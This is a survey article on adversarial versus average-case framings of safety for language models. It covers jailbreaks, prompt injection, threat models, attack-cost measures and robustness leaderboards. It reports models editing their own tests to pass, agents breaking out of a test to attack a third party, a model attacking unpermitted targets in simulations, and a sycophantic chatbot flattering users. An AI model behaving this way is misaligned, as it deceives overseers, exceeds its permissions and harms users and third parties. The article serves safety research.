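# Adversarial and distributional framings of safety for language and multimodal models

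## What do the two framings of safety say?

A language model is a program that continues text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, it learns from a vast amount of text which word or word fragment is likely to come next. A chatbot is a language model with further training, called fine-tuning, that teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. A multimodal model handles more than one kind of material, most often text and images, and sometimes sound or video. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, classify all of these as general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many tasks in many settings. By their count, at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week.

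Pre-training alone does little to make a model treat dangerous requests differently from harmless ones, so developers train it to refuse the dangerous ones. According to Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, developers usually collect a large set of requests that the model should refuse, then fine-tune it until it becomes less likely to comply with them. The training material may be example answers for the model to copy (supervised fine-tuning) or people's judgements about which of its own answers are better (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Both methods change how likely the model is to refuse but do not install a rule it must obey, so a model that has learned to refuse can still comply.

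The distributional framing judges a model by how often and how badly it fails on the inputs people ordinarily send. The adversarial framing judges it by what an opponent can achieve by choosing inputs to make it fail. A hospital that wants to know how many of its patients will get bad advice this year needs the distributional framing, while someone who wants to know whether a determined stranger can extract instructions for a weapon needs the adversarial one.

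### From the average to the worst case

Both framings start from $h(x)$, the expected harm from a model's response to an input $x$, which may be a question, a long conversation or a picture with a caption. Harm is an expectation even for a single input because chatbots usually generate text partly at random and may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. If harm is 1 for a forbidden response and 0 for any other, $h(x)$ is the probability of a forbidden response.

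The distributional framing adds a distribution $D$, a description of which inputs arrive and how often. Average risk is then

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,h(x)\,]$$

or the harm from each input, weighted by how frequently that input turns up. Nobody knows $D$ exactly, so testers estimate the average from a sample. The result also belongs to its own $D$. Inputs unlike those in the sample (out-of-distribution inputs, such as messages in a new language or from a later year) may carry quite another risk.

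The adversarial framing swaps frequency for choice. If $A$ is the set of inputs that an attacker may choose from, worst-case risk is

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \max_{x \in A}\, h(x)$$

and how often $x$ occurs in ordinary use has dropped out of the formula altogether.

Suppose a model behaves harmlessly unless a message contains one odd phrase, which appears in one in a million ordinary messages. The average risk over ordinary messages is one in a million, while the worst-case risk is 1. Qi and colleagues use the same figure to point out that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time for an attacker who controls the trigger. The average risk still matters at scale, because if 700 million people each sent one message a week, the phrase would cause about 700 accidental failures a week.

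Two further measures lie between these extremes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start with an ordinary input and let an opponent alter it within a permitted set of changes $S$:

$$R_{\text{near}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in S}\, h(x+\delta)\,\right]$$

For images, $S$ is typically the set of changes that shift no pixel by more than a small amount. In the example of the odd phrase, $R_{\text{near}}$ is the share of ordinary messages that a permitted edit could turn into a message containing it. Because the formula averages over inputs drawn from $D$, it gives an expectation rather than a guarantee for every input, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust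 Learning*, relax the requirement further by ignoring the worst fraction $\rho$ of the changes around each input. Adjusting $\rho$ lets a developer move gradually from resisting essentially all changes to resisting most of them. This framing suits doctored photographs better than chatbots, because someone attacking a chatbot usually writes the whole message and has no original to stay close to.

The other intermediate measure limits the attacker's resources. Write $\pi$ for a strategy of attack, $c(\pi)$ for its cost and $H(\pi)$ for the harm it can expect to obtain. Budgeted risk is

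$$R(B) = \max_{\pi\,:\,c(\pi) \le B}\, H(\pi)$$

the greatest harm available for an outlay of $B$. An attacker who knows nothing about the odd phrase, and tries ordinary messages at random, has about a 0.1% chance of hitting it in a thousand attempts. One who can inspect the model's internals may need far fewer. Cryptographers have long judged systems this way, by the effort a break demands, which they call the work factor.

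Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply the idea to language models. They run $N$ trials of an attack on a model and count how many, $k(\lambda)$, have succeeded by step $\lambda$. The estimated risk is the share

$$\hat{R}(\lambda) = \frac{k(\lambda)}{N}$$

which they then plot against the computation the steps consumed. Their reason is easy to see in a case they imagine. Asked for a defamatory article, one model complies at once and another gives in on the tenth attempt. The attack success rate after ten attempts is 100% for both. They also measured something close to this. Against two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, they used an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the refused request. Within ten steps it succeeded on 99% of the forbidden behaviours with the smallest model and 97% with the largest of the three they tested, which looks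 like no difference. Yet reaching a 50% success rate took 15.5 trillion arithmetic operations per prompt for the smallest and 38.9 trillion for the largest. Part of that gap is merely the larger model costing more to run, since the count includes the target's own computation, and an attacker who uses someone else's servers may not pay that bill.

An attacker's budget can also be a number of attempts. If an input gets a forbidden answer with probability $p$ each time, $N$ independent tries get at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. At $p = 1\%$, a hundred tries have about a 63% chance of success. For this reason, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that tests with a single attempt understate the danger from anyone who can easily try many times.

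Testers can't search all of $A$ or try every strategy, so the worst failure they find gives only a lower bound on any maximum in these formulas. If they miss the true maximum, the model looks safer than it is, usually by an unknown amount. A sample average can be too high or too low, but statisticians know how to put a margin of error on it.

A measurement is fully adversarial only if an opponent can examine the model and choose new attacks in response. A fixed batch of attacks does not meet this condition, because it is just another distribution of inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how estimates of harm for single queries can be averaged over either natural user behaviour or the output of a jailbreaking algorithm.

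### Adversarial examples, from images to chatbots

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the study of hostile inputs to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. Its modern form dates from 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They found such a change for every image they tried. The altered images looked the same as the originals to a person, but the network labelled a whole series of them "ostrich". Their results on handwritten digits show how much the average and worst cases can differ. One small network misread 1.64% of the ordinary digits in its test set.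 On its training images, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) caused no errors, while changes found by search, averaging only 0.058, made it misread every image. Szegedy and colleagues called such inputs "adversarial examples" and described them as lying in low-probability pockets that random sampling seldom hits. Digits altered to fool one classifier also fooled others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair.

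With chatbots, attackers try to get past a refusal rather than change a label. An early case was Microsoft's Tay in 2016, which Qi and colleagues cite as an example of casual users provoking bad behaviour out of curiosity or for fun. In 2023 researchers showed that deliberate attacks could defeat refusal training. Some wrapped a forbidden request in role-play or an encoding. Others adapted a method from attacks on image models, using the model's own gradients (the calculations that show how each small change to the input affects the output) to find a string of characters that steered it away from refusing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that human experts and attack algorithms can still consistently get round the safeguards on frontier systems. One competition found more than 60,000 exploits against 19 production systems. The same document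 also reports that developers have significantly raised the effort an attacker needs. In terms of the formulas, $R_{\text{worst}}$ remains bad, but $R(B)$ at a small budget has improved.

### Describing an attack

A jailbreak is an input a user gives a model to make it produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish two forms of prompt injection. In the indirect form, a third party hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to redirect the model from its user's task, and the user may be innocent. In the direct form, the user supplies the injected text, and this overlaps with jailbreaking.

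The claim that a system "resists jailbreaks" means little without a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know, what they can do and what resources they have. The threat model specifies the $A$ and the $B$ that the formulas leave undefined. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker can see the model's internals, to black-box access, where they can only send inputs and observe outputs. An attacker who needs one particular error has a harder task than one who will accept any error. Gilmer and colleagues add the attacker's freedom of action and whether the attacker or defender moves first. In one of their examples, a pirate streams a boxing match past an automated copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film it off a television screen because the paying customers don't mind, so a filter that resists only imperceptible changes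 would guard against an attack the pirate doesn't need to use.

In red teaming, people or programs attack a system to find its failures. In adversarial training, the developer searches for inputs that the model handles badly and trains the model on them. The classical version does this by minimising $R_{\text{near}}$.

### Safety and security

Older industries distinguish safety from security. In aviation, safety covers the equipment standards and procedures that prevent accidents, and security covers passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors. Qi and colleagues apply this distinction to AI. In their account, safety is mainly protection from accidental harm. Security is protection from intentional harm, and much of it involves guarding the system itself, including its training data and guardrails. They also connect each with a different mathematical objective. Accidents stay fairly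 stable once engineers have identified them, so a developer can estimate their frequency and minimise the average harm. Attackers change their methods, so a defender has to minimise the maximum harm.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message sent down a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to detect corruption from noise. But an opponent can rewrite the message and compute a new checksum to match. To stop the opponent, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

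The distinction between safety and security doesn't map perfectly onto the two framings. It sorts harms by intent, whereas the framings differ in who picks the test inputs. Real traffic includes some malicious users, and what they obtain counts towards the average risk. The people who baited Tay for amusement don't fit well under either safety or security. Refusal training combines the two framings, because developers gather hostile requests by red teaming and then minimise an average over that fixed collection. Many people also use "AI safety" to mean both safety and security, as Lin and colleagues observe of the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*.

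Qi and colleagues are mainly concerned about risks that get missed when safety and security are treated separately. An attack on a system can harm the public, so security is often a precondition of safety, but a regulator who reads "AI safety" narrowly may leave attacks out. There is a similar case in medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration already had risk-management rules for safety, but it still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make manufacturers consider cybersecurity. Developers can also overlook attacks. Qi and colleagues counted 299 occurrences of "safety" in the 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama 2 models and five of "security", none of the five about AI security.

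Conversely, a team preoccupied with determined attackers may discard easy measures that prevent accidents because such attackers would bypass them. Qi and colleagues give refusal training as an example. Jailbreaks defeat it easily, but it still reduces accidental harm, so they want its resistance to attack and its prevention of accidents judged separately. They cite a precedent in image recognition, where Hendrycks and Dietterich reported in 2019 that a defence attackers had already broken still made classifiers substantially more robust to common, unplanned distortions.

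## Why treat safety as a contest with an adversary?

If a defence that attackers have broken can still prevent accidents, a developer might settle for preventing accidents. People who want more usually rely on one of four arguments. Two are about attackers, one is about the size of the possible harm, and one holds that training can have the same effect as an attacker, even when no attacker is present. The arguments have different premises, so a reader can accept some and reject others.

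### An attacker does not draw at random

The simplest argument is that a failure rate describes inputs drawn at random from some distribution, while attackers choose their inputs deliberately. A low failure rate alone is therefore poor evidence about whether an attacker will succeed.

Take a combination lock with five wheels. One of its 100,000 settings opens it, so a passer-by who spins the wheels once has a 1 in 100,000 chance. A thief who goes on spinning at random does better. With $p$ at 1 in 100,000, the formula for $k$ independent tries (none of which affects another), $1-(1-p)^k$, gives:

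| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

A thief who tries every setting of a lock with five ten-digit wheels will open it within 100,000 tries. A thief who can feel each wheel click into place needs at most 50, ten per wheel. A sixth wheel would make a passer-by's random guess ten times less likely to succeed, but the thief who feels the clicks would need at most ten more tries. In a random environment, each precaution multiplies the probability of failure by a small number, but against an adversary who gets feedback on partial progress, it may add only a few steps.

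A chatbot that fails on 1 in 100,000 ordinary messages will fail about ten times in a million messages, mostly with people who weren't trying to cause a failure. An attacker can make a failure more likely by asking the same question repeatedly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports tests of several open models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B produced one answer per request by choosing the most likely word at each step, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automated judge scored the answers, and wrongly flagging even one answer in 10,000 would make many safe requests look like failures, so the larger figures may be somewhat too high.

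Rewording a request can matter far more than repeating it. The same researchers had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to craft an attack. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B's chance of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. With that paraphrase, someone would need about four tries on average to get a harmful answer, rather than millions.

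Attackers can also use their experience of what tends to work to guide a search. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report for the research non-profit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 random combinations of publicly known jailbreak techniques and 500 combinations made under an expert's guidance. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as explosives or cyberattacks. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (6.3%) and 385 of the expert-guided ones (77%) were universal. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231. Neither method found any universal combinations against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

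Random testing badly understated what an expert could do to Grok and Gemini, which supports the argument, but it had already found the same weak spots. Across the two models and five fields, the success rates of the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.93. A random test can therefore be a good guide to which system is weaker even when it badly understates how weak that system is. Attackers can also choose which system to use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the work, points out that someone refused by one model will probably try others, so the model that matters is the weakest capable one within reach.

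The calculation has to account for $p$ varying from one request to another. Suppose a model fails at an average rate of 1 in 100,000 over 1,000 forbidden requests. If every request has that rate, 100,000 tries at each will break about 63% of them. If instead one request fails once in a hundred tries and the other 999 never fail, the average is the same, but the same effort breaks only that one request, typically within the first hundred or so tries. Putting the average into the formula therefore overstates the chance of success for an attacker who needs one particular answer and understates it for one who will accept any.

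Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found real models between these extremes. They used records of repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful prompts and confirmed that the formula describes each prompt taken separately. Averaged over all the prompts, success rose more slowly, roughly as

$$-\log(\text{average success after } k \text{ tries}) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

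where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and the type of attack. The cause is a minority of prompts with tiny values of $p$, which hold out for a very long time. Llama 3 8B was an exception because attackers broke every prompt within the permitted number of tries, leaving no holdouts to slow the average down. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes even the corrected curve. Its analysis finds no clean power law, and it traces a speed-up that others had reported at very large numbers of tries to the limited size of their datasets. Anyone extrapolating from a hundred tries to a million should expect to be wrong by a good deal.

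Repeated attempts may also not be independent. Later attempts are more likely to succeed if the attacker learns from each refusal, and less likely if the developer notices the refused requests and closes the account or fixes the weakness. FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave, interviewed in mid-2026 for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, thinks account bans are a weak defense for now because resellers make new accounts cheap.

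### Who moves last

The developer of Grok could reply that the 385 successful attacks can be used as training examples. According to Gilmer and colleagues, that works when the attack is fixed without reference to the defender's model, because the defender can then collect samples from the distribution of attack inputs and train on them. If the attack depends on the model, the inputs change whenever the model changes, so the defender has no fixed distribution to learn. A defender who moves first therefore has to withstand every attack that might follow, while one who moves second has to deal only with the attack already made.

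In earlier research on image classifiers, several teams built detectors that recognised the statistical traces of known attacks. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then designed attacks to evade these detectors and defeated many of them. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that this and related work showed to be weaker than first reported.

The 2026 leaderboard fits the same pattern. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and two models resisted every attack tested. Gleave estimates in the interview that a determined expert who is free to adapt could break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models within weeks.

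But the argument is weaker when the contest goes on for many rounds. Spammers and spam filters have taken turns for decades, and a filter can be worth having even though someone will get past it next month. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a repeated game changes what the defender should do, and that a defender who reacts quickly may not need to foresee every attack. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can respond to attacks by patching it, but the developer of an open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download, can't patch the copies already released. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives this as a reason such models are hard to defend. Gleave reports that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight release. The order of play therefore matters most for open-weight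 models, and for harms so large that waiting to learn from the first one is unacceptable.

### When one failure is too many

The argument from high stakes is that some failures do damage that no number of good answers can repair. A system in wide use will also produce failures too rare to appear in testing. A good average test score is therefore not enough to justify releasing it.

The second premise is easy to check. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong with a model that fails once in 100,000 times, and that model will still fail about ten times in its first million messages. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, allow each message its own probability of failure $p_i$, so that the chance of at least one failure in $n$ messages is

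$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Much of this risk often comes from the few messages with the largest $p_i$. Jones and colleagues therefore estimated $p_i$ for each test message, including those that had produced no failure. They then fitted a curve to the ten highest values and extended it to larger numbers of messages. When they used 900 messages to forecast the largest $p_i$ among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

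This argument doesn't involve an adversary, however, and the average-risk formula can accommodate it. If $h(x)$ is a million times larger for a catastrophe than for a rude reply, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe adds as much to the average risk as a certain rude reply. The argument is a reason not to count all failures alike or trust small tests. It supports the adversarial framing only if people will deliberately seek out the catastrophic failures. That is plausible for instructions to make a weapon, since the person who can do the most harm with them is the person trying hardest to get them, but false for a fatal error in medical advice, which can reach a patient who asked in good faith. The distinction also matters for the forecasts, because Jones and colleagues assume that later messages come from the same distribution as the test messages, and their simulated attackers don't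 adapt.

The US government has acted on the view that a single failure can justify restricting a model, regardless of how it performs for other users. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 shortly after the model's release in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restrictions on June 30 after Anthropic dealt with the problem.

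### Training as the adversary

Gilmer and colleagues regard adversarial examples as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Whatever optimises the measure does not have to be a person. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) builds on this idea in its argument about the helper systems that developers use to train or check a main system. One such helper is a reward model, which is trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer.

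1. Developers train their main systems to score well with a learned helper, such as a reward model or an automated overseer.
2. Every learned helper so far has errors, meaning bad outputs that get high scores.
3. Training changes the main system in whatever direction raises the score, deserved or not.
4. So training will tend to find the helper's errors, even if no human being is attacking anything.

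There is direct evidence for the conclusion. Reward models for language give high scores to some gibberish, so developers have to add a penalty that keeps the main model close to its starting point. In another case that FAR.AI cites, human judges rewarded a system that only appeared to grasp an object. For the second premise, FAR.AI relies on its own experiments with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. The researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games. A later version still won 76% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, though about 2,000 are enough for superhuman play. This is good evidence that very capable systems can have errors that an opponent can exploit with relatively little computation. It is weaker evidence that models will find such errors in ordinary training,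 because the researchers built the opponent to exploit them.

The strength of the pressure depends on the training method. In ratings it described as subjective, FAR.AI put the risk of exploitation at high when the main system learns directly from the helper's scores. It rated imitation learning, in which a system copies examples, low to medium, because the system isn't rewarded for the helper's mistakes. It gave the same rating to a tool that only inspects the finished system, but the pressure returns if a developer responds to failed inspections by adjusting the training until the system passes. A person who watches the training can correct the helper's errors as they are discovered, provided the same outputs don't also fool the person.

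This kind of failure is called reward hacking. In The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave discusses the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face. Gleave argues that this is an old behaviour with greater reach, since models that once edited their own tests to get a pass can now break into a third party's computers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes something similar. Told only to complete a cybersecurity test, the model attacked targets that weren't permitted, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The attacks were simulated, and the filters meant to block such activity were switched off. The result shows harm without a human attacker, but it doesn't establish that training against a faulty score caused it.

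### Different reasons for assuming the worst

Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, warns against concluding that training itself is an enemy, a mistake he caught in his own reasoning. People assume the worst for several reasons, and how they should answer the objection that the feared event is far-fetched depends on the reason.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Is the bad outcome likely? | Answer to "that is far-fetched" |
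|---|---|---|
| Something is optimising against the developer | Yes, because a search will find it | Show that nothing is searching, or that the bad options don't exist or are too hard to find |
| Most of the available outcomes are bad | Yes, because a blind choice will usually land on one | Argue about what share of them is bad |
| The developer wants a general solution | Not necessarily | A solution to the hard case will also work in easier ones |
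| Effort makes most difference in bad scenarios | Not necessarily | Work where the extra effort counts |
| Many unlikely things could each go wrong | Each one is unlikely | Remove them anyway |

Cryptographers reason in the third way. They assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though they know that usually nobody does, because a method that survives this assumption works everywhere else. The fourth reason depends on how likely a person thinks disaster is. If the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as work accumulates, extra work changes the odds most when they are about even. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely should then plan for worse worlds than they expect, and someone who thinks it is likely should plan for better ones. Shlegeris adds a more general reason, that people's plans tend to be too optimistic.

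The warning about training concerns the first two rows. Suppose a developer has built an AI system with harmful aims, and ten clever people inspect its proposals. Blocking some of its possible tricks achieves little, since it can choose one they missed. The training procedure that produced the system, by contrast, adjusts the model in small steps to improve a score and doesn't select for harm. If half of the models it might have produced are safe, the chance of getting a safe one is about half. The risk from training therefore depends on how common dangerous models are among the possibilities, not just on whether any exist.

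FAR.AI's argument still holds, but in a narrower form. Training favours outputs that score higher. If an error in the reward model gives a harmful output a higher score than a good one, training pushes towards harm, and worst-case reasoning about that error is appropriate. If harm doesn't affect the score, training doesn't push towards it, and the question is again how often it occurs. A developer therefore has to ask, for each kind of failure, whether it raises the score.

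A researcher who replied to the post, and whose doctoral thesis was about worst-case assumptions, was more doubtful of the approach. He thought such assumptions usually make a problem much harder, and he expected most of them to make it impossible. He had more hope that assumptions grounded in experiments would carry over to much more capable systems. He did not expect anyone to make language models fully robust with the techniques then available. As long as the attacker's options include every ordinary input, average risk can't exceed worst-case risk, so a guarantee against the worst case also covers ordinary use. The disagreement is instead over whether anyone can get such a guarantee, and what developers leave undone while they try.

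### Has robustness lagged behind capability?

Alongside its 2023 argument, FAR.AI forecast that resistance to attack might continue to lag behind average performance as systems improved. It gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before transformative AI arrived, 45% that they would solve it afterwards and 35% that they never would. Solving it required only that nobody could practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. To test the forecast, FAR.AI proposed measuring how fast capability and robustness each improve with scale.

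*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports one such check on classification tasks. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. When the researchers doubled the computation used for both attacks and adversarial training, the attacker gained an advantage at every model size they studied, although the trend suggested that adversarial training might eventually favor the defender in larger models.

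Evidence from commercial systems in 2025 supported the same conclusion. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and in data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). A more capable model can even be easier to attack, for instance when the attacker writes in a code that the model understands but a weaker monitoring program doesn't. AISI attributed the differences in robustness mainly to how much effort developers had put into defence. That effort had some effect, as the time experts needed to extract forbidden biological information rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two systems released six months apart.

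By July 2026 developers differed widely in how well their models resisted attack. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood all 1,500 of the leaderboard's prepared attacks. Grok 4.5 no longer had its predecessor's universal jailbreaks in biology, but it had as many or more in the other four fields. FAR.AI's summary concludes that "security today is a choice", because the stronger companies already use defences that would close the gaps. Gleave had spent a decade mostly convinced that the problem was unsolvable. He now thinks the defender has the advantage in one area, stopping a language model from giving detailed help with a harmful request over several turns. The attacker, he says, must keep the model cooperating through thousands of words without any monitor noticing, which is much harder than making a classifier mislabel a picture.

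So far, the forecast has been right that greater capability would not bring robustness. The more pessimistic reading, that defenders can't narrow the gap even when they invest in it, now looks wrong for the best-defended hosted models. Gleave remains pessimistic about open-weight models and about dual-use requests, where the same answer helps both attackers and defenders. Jailbreak tests also don't measure what worried FAR.AI most in 2023, which was that a main system would learn to exploit the helper system training it. The record of reward hacking is better evidence about that risk, and it offers little reassurance.

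## What speaks against that framing?

Some critics of the adversarial framing accept that attackers matter but think researchers have studied the wrong ones. Others think attackers cause too small a share of the harm, or that defending against them burdens everyone else too much.

### Attackers who follow unrealistic rules

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers presented as contributions to security used roughly the rules behind $R_{\text{near}}$, which allow an attacker only small changes to an ordinary input. They looked for a real product or system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no convincing example. They concluded that the papers mostly studied toy games with no connection to a specific security concern.

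They proposed sorting attackers by how freely they can choose an input:

| Kind of freedom | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so slightly that nobody can see it | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A harasser edits a compromising photograph to get it past a social network's filter |
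| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | An innocent-sounding advertisement makes a voice assistant buy something |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | A spam email still has to advertise the product |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Several of the papers warned that someone could put subtle marks on a stop sign to make a self-driving car misread it. That takes expertise and may not work on the car in question, whereas anyone can knock the sign over, which always works. Wind knocks signs over too, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway.

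With even less effort, an attacker could submit unaltered images until the classifier got one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack". Many of the defences they reviewed increased the number of mistakes on unaltered images, which makes this attack easier. They also tested Mądry and colleagues' defence for handwritten digits, the best then available, which nobody had broken under the attack rules it was designed for. When they altered only the background and left the digit legible, the defended classifier failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, typically within about six tries.

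Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, argued instead that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, and that the error rate on an ordinary test set doesn't measure any of these. A defence that makes a few more random mistakes could still be worthwhile if it removes the predictable ones.

Most of the charge doesn't apply to research on jailbreaks, because researchers there generally let the attacker write the whole message. A string of gibberish after a request would look odd to a person, but usually nobody reads it. Some tests now also specify the attacker's goal and the cost of the attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold, and the testers found no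 universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

Jailbreak research still has to account for simpler alternatives, just as research on altering stop signs to fool vision models has to account for attackers who knock the signs over. Instead of jailbreaking a model, an attacker can switch to a weaker one, use a search engine or read a textbook. Counting forbidden answers doesn't establish that jailbreaking was the attacker's best option or that the answers were useful.

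### Harm without an attacker

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users did not have to attack the model to get these answers. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

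OpenAI ran safety tests that could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and none of them tested for sycophancy. Critics of the adversarial framing worry about this kind of gap, where a company prepares for hostile users and neglects other risks.

Yet OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of ordinary users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the user data looked good. Sampling ordinary use didn't help because a thumbs-up shows only that a user is pleased, and flattery pleases people.

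OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training, and it initially assessed that this probably made the problem worse. That fits FAR.AI's argument about training as an adversary, so one version of the adversarial framing covers the episode, though a test for jailbreaks would not have caught it.

Some ordinary users are also much less able to cope with a bad answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, though the groups overlap. With more than 800 million weekly users, the first two shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological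 Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

These are counts of people who may be in trouble, not of people whom ChatGPT harmed. But if it answered even 1% of the 1.2 million badly, that would be 12,000 people a week. OpenAI acknowledges that the estimates are also uncertain. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of messages. If a detector caught all of those and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the others, about half of the messages it flagged would be false positives.

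The rarity of these conversations is a reason to go looking for failures even when nobody is attacking. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI therefore tests its models on difficult conversations, chosen because they are likely to produce a bad response. It also estimates how often bad responses occur in real traffic. For an update to GPT-5 in 2025, its figures allow a comparison:

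| Area | Bad responses in chosen hard cases, before and after | Reduction in hard cases | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

Testing on the hard cases gave the right direction of change in all three areas but overstated the improvement in two. OpenAI did the grading itself, using automated graders for the hard cases, and counted any response that fell short of its guidelines as "bad". Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers, but they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A developer can search for failures to check whether a fix works, but not to estimate how many people it will reach.

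Tests can also miss vulnerable people by scoring an answer's safety without regard to who will act on it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and personal finance. Each field had four themes, with six questions per theme modelled on Reddit posts seeking advice. Health and finance professionals then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, with details such as income, debts and illnesses. OpenAI's o3 scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without any information about the user and once with a client's profile.

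Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). With the profile of a highly vulnerable client, the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For low-vulnerability clients, they scored 5 to 6. Medium vulnerability changed the scores by about a point for health questions and hardly at all for finance questions.

Real users might mention their circumstances and get better advice. To test this, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. One version used the facts professionals considered most relevant, and the other used those regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were much the same. Even with five facts, answers for highly vulnerable clients scored a little under 4, about a point below the score given by a judge who saw no profile.

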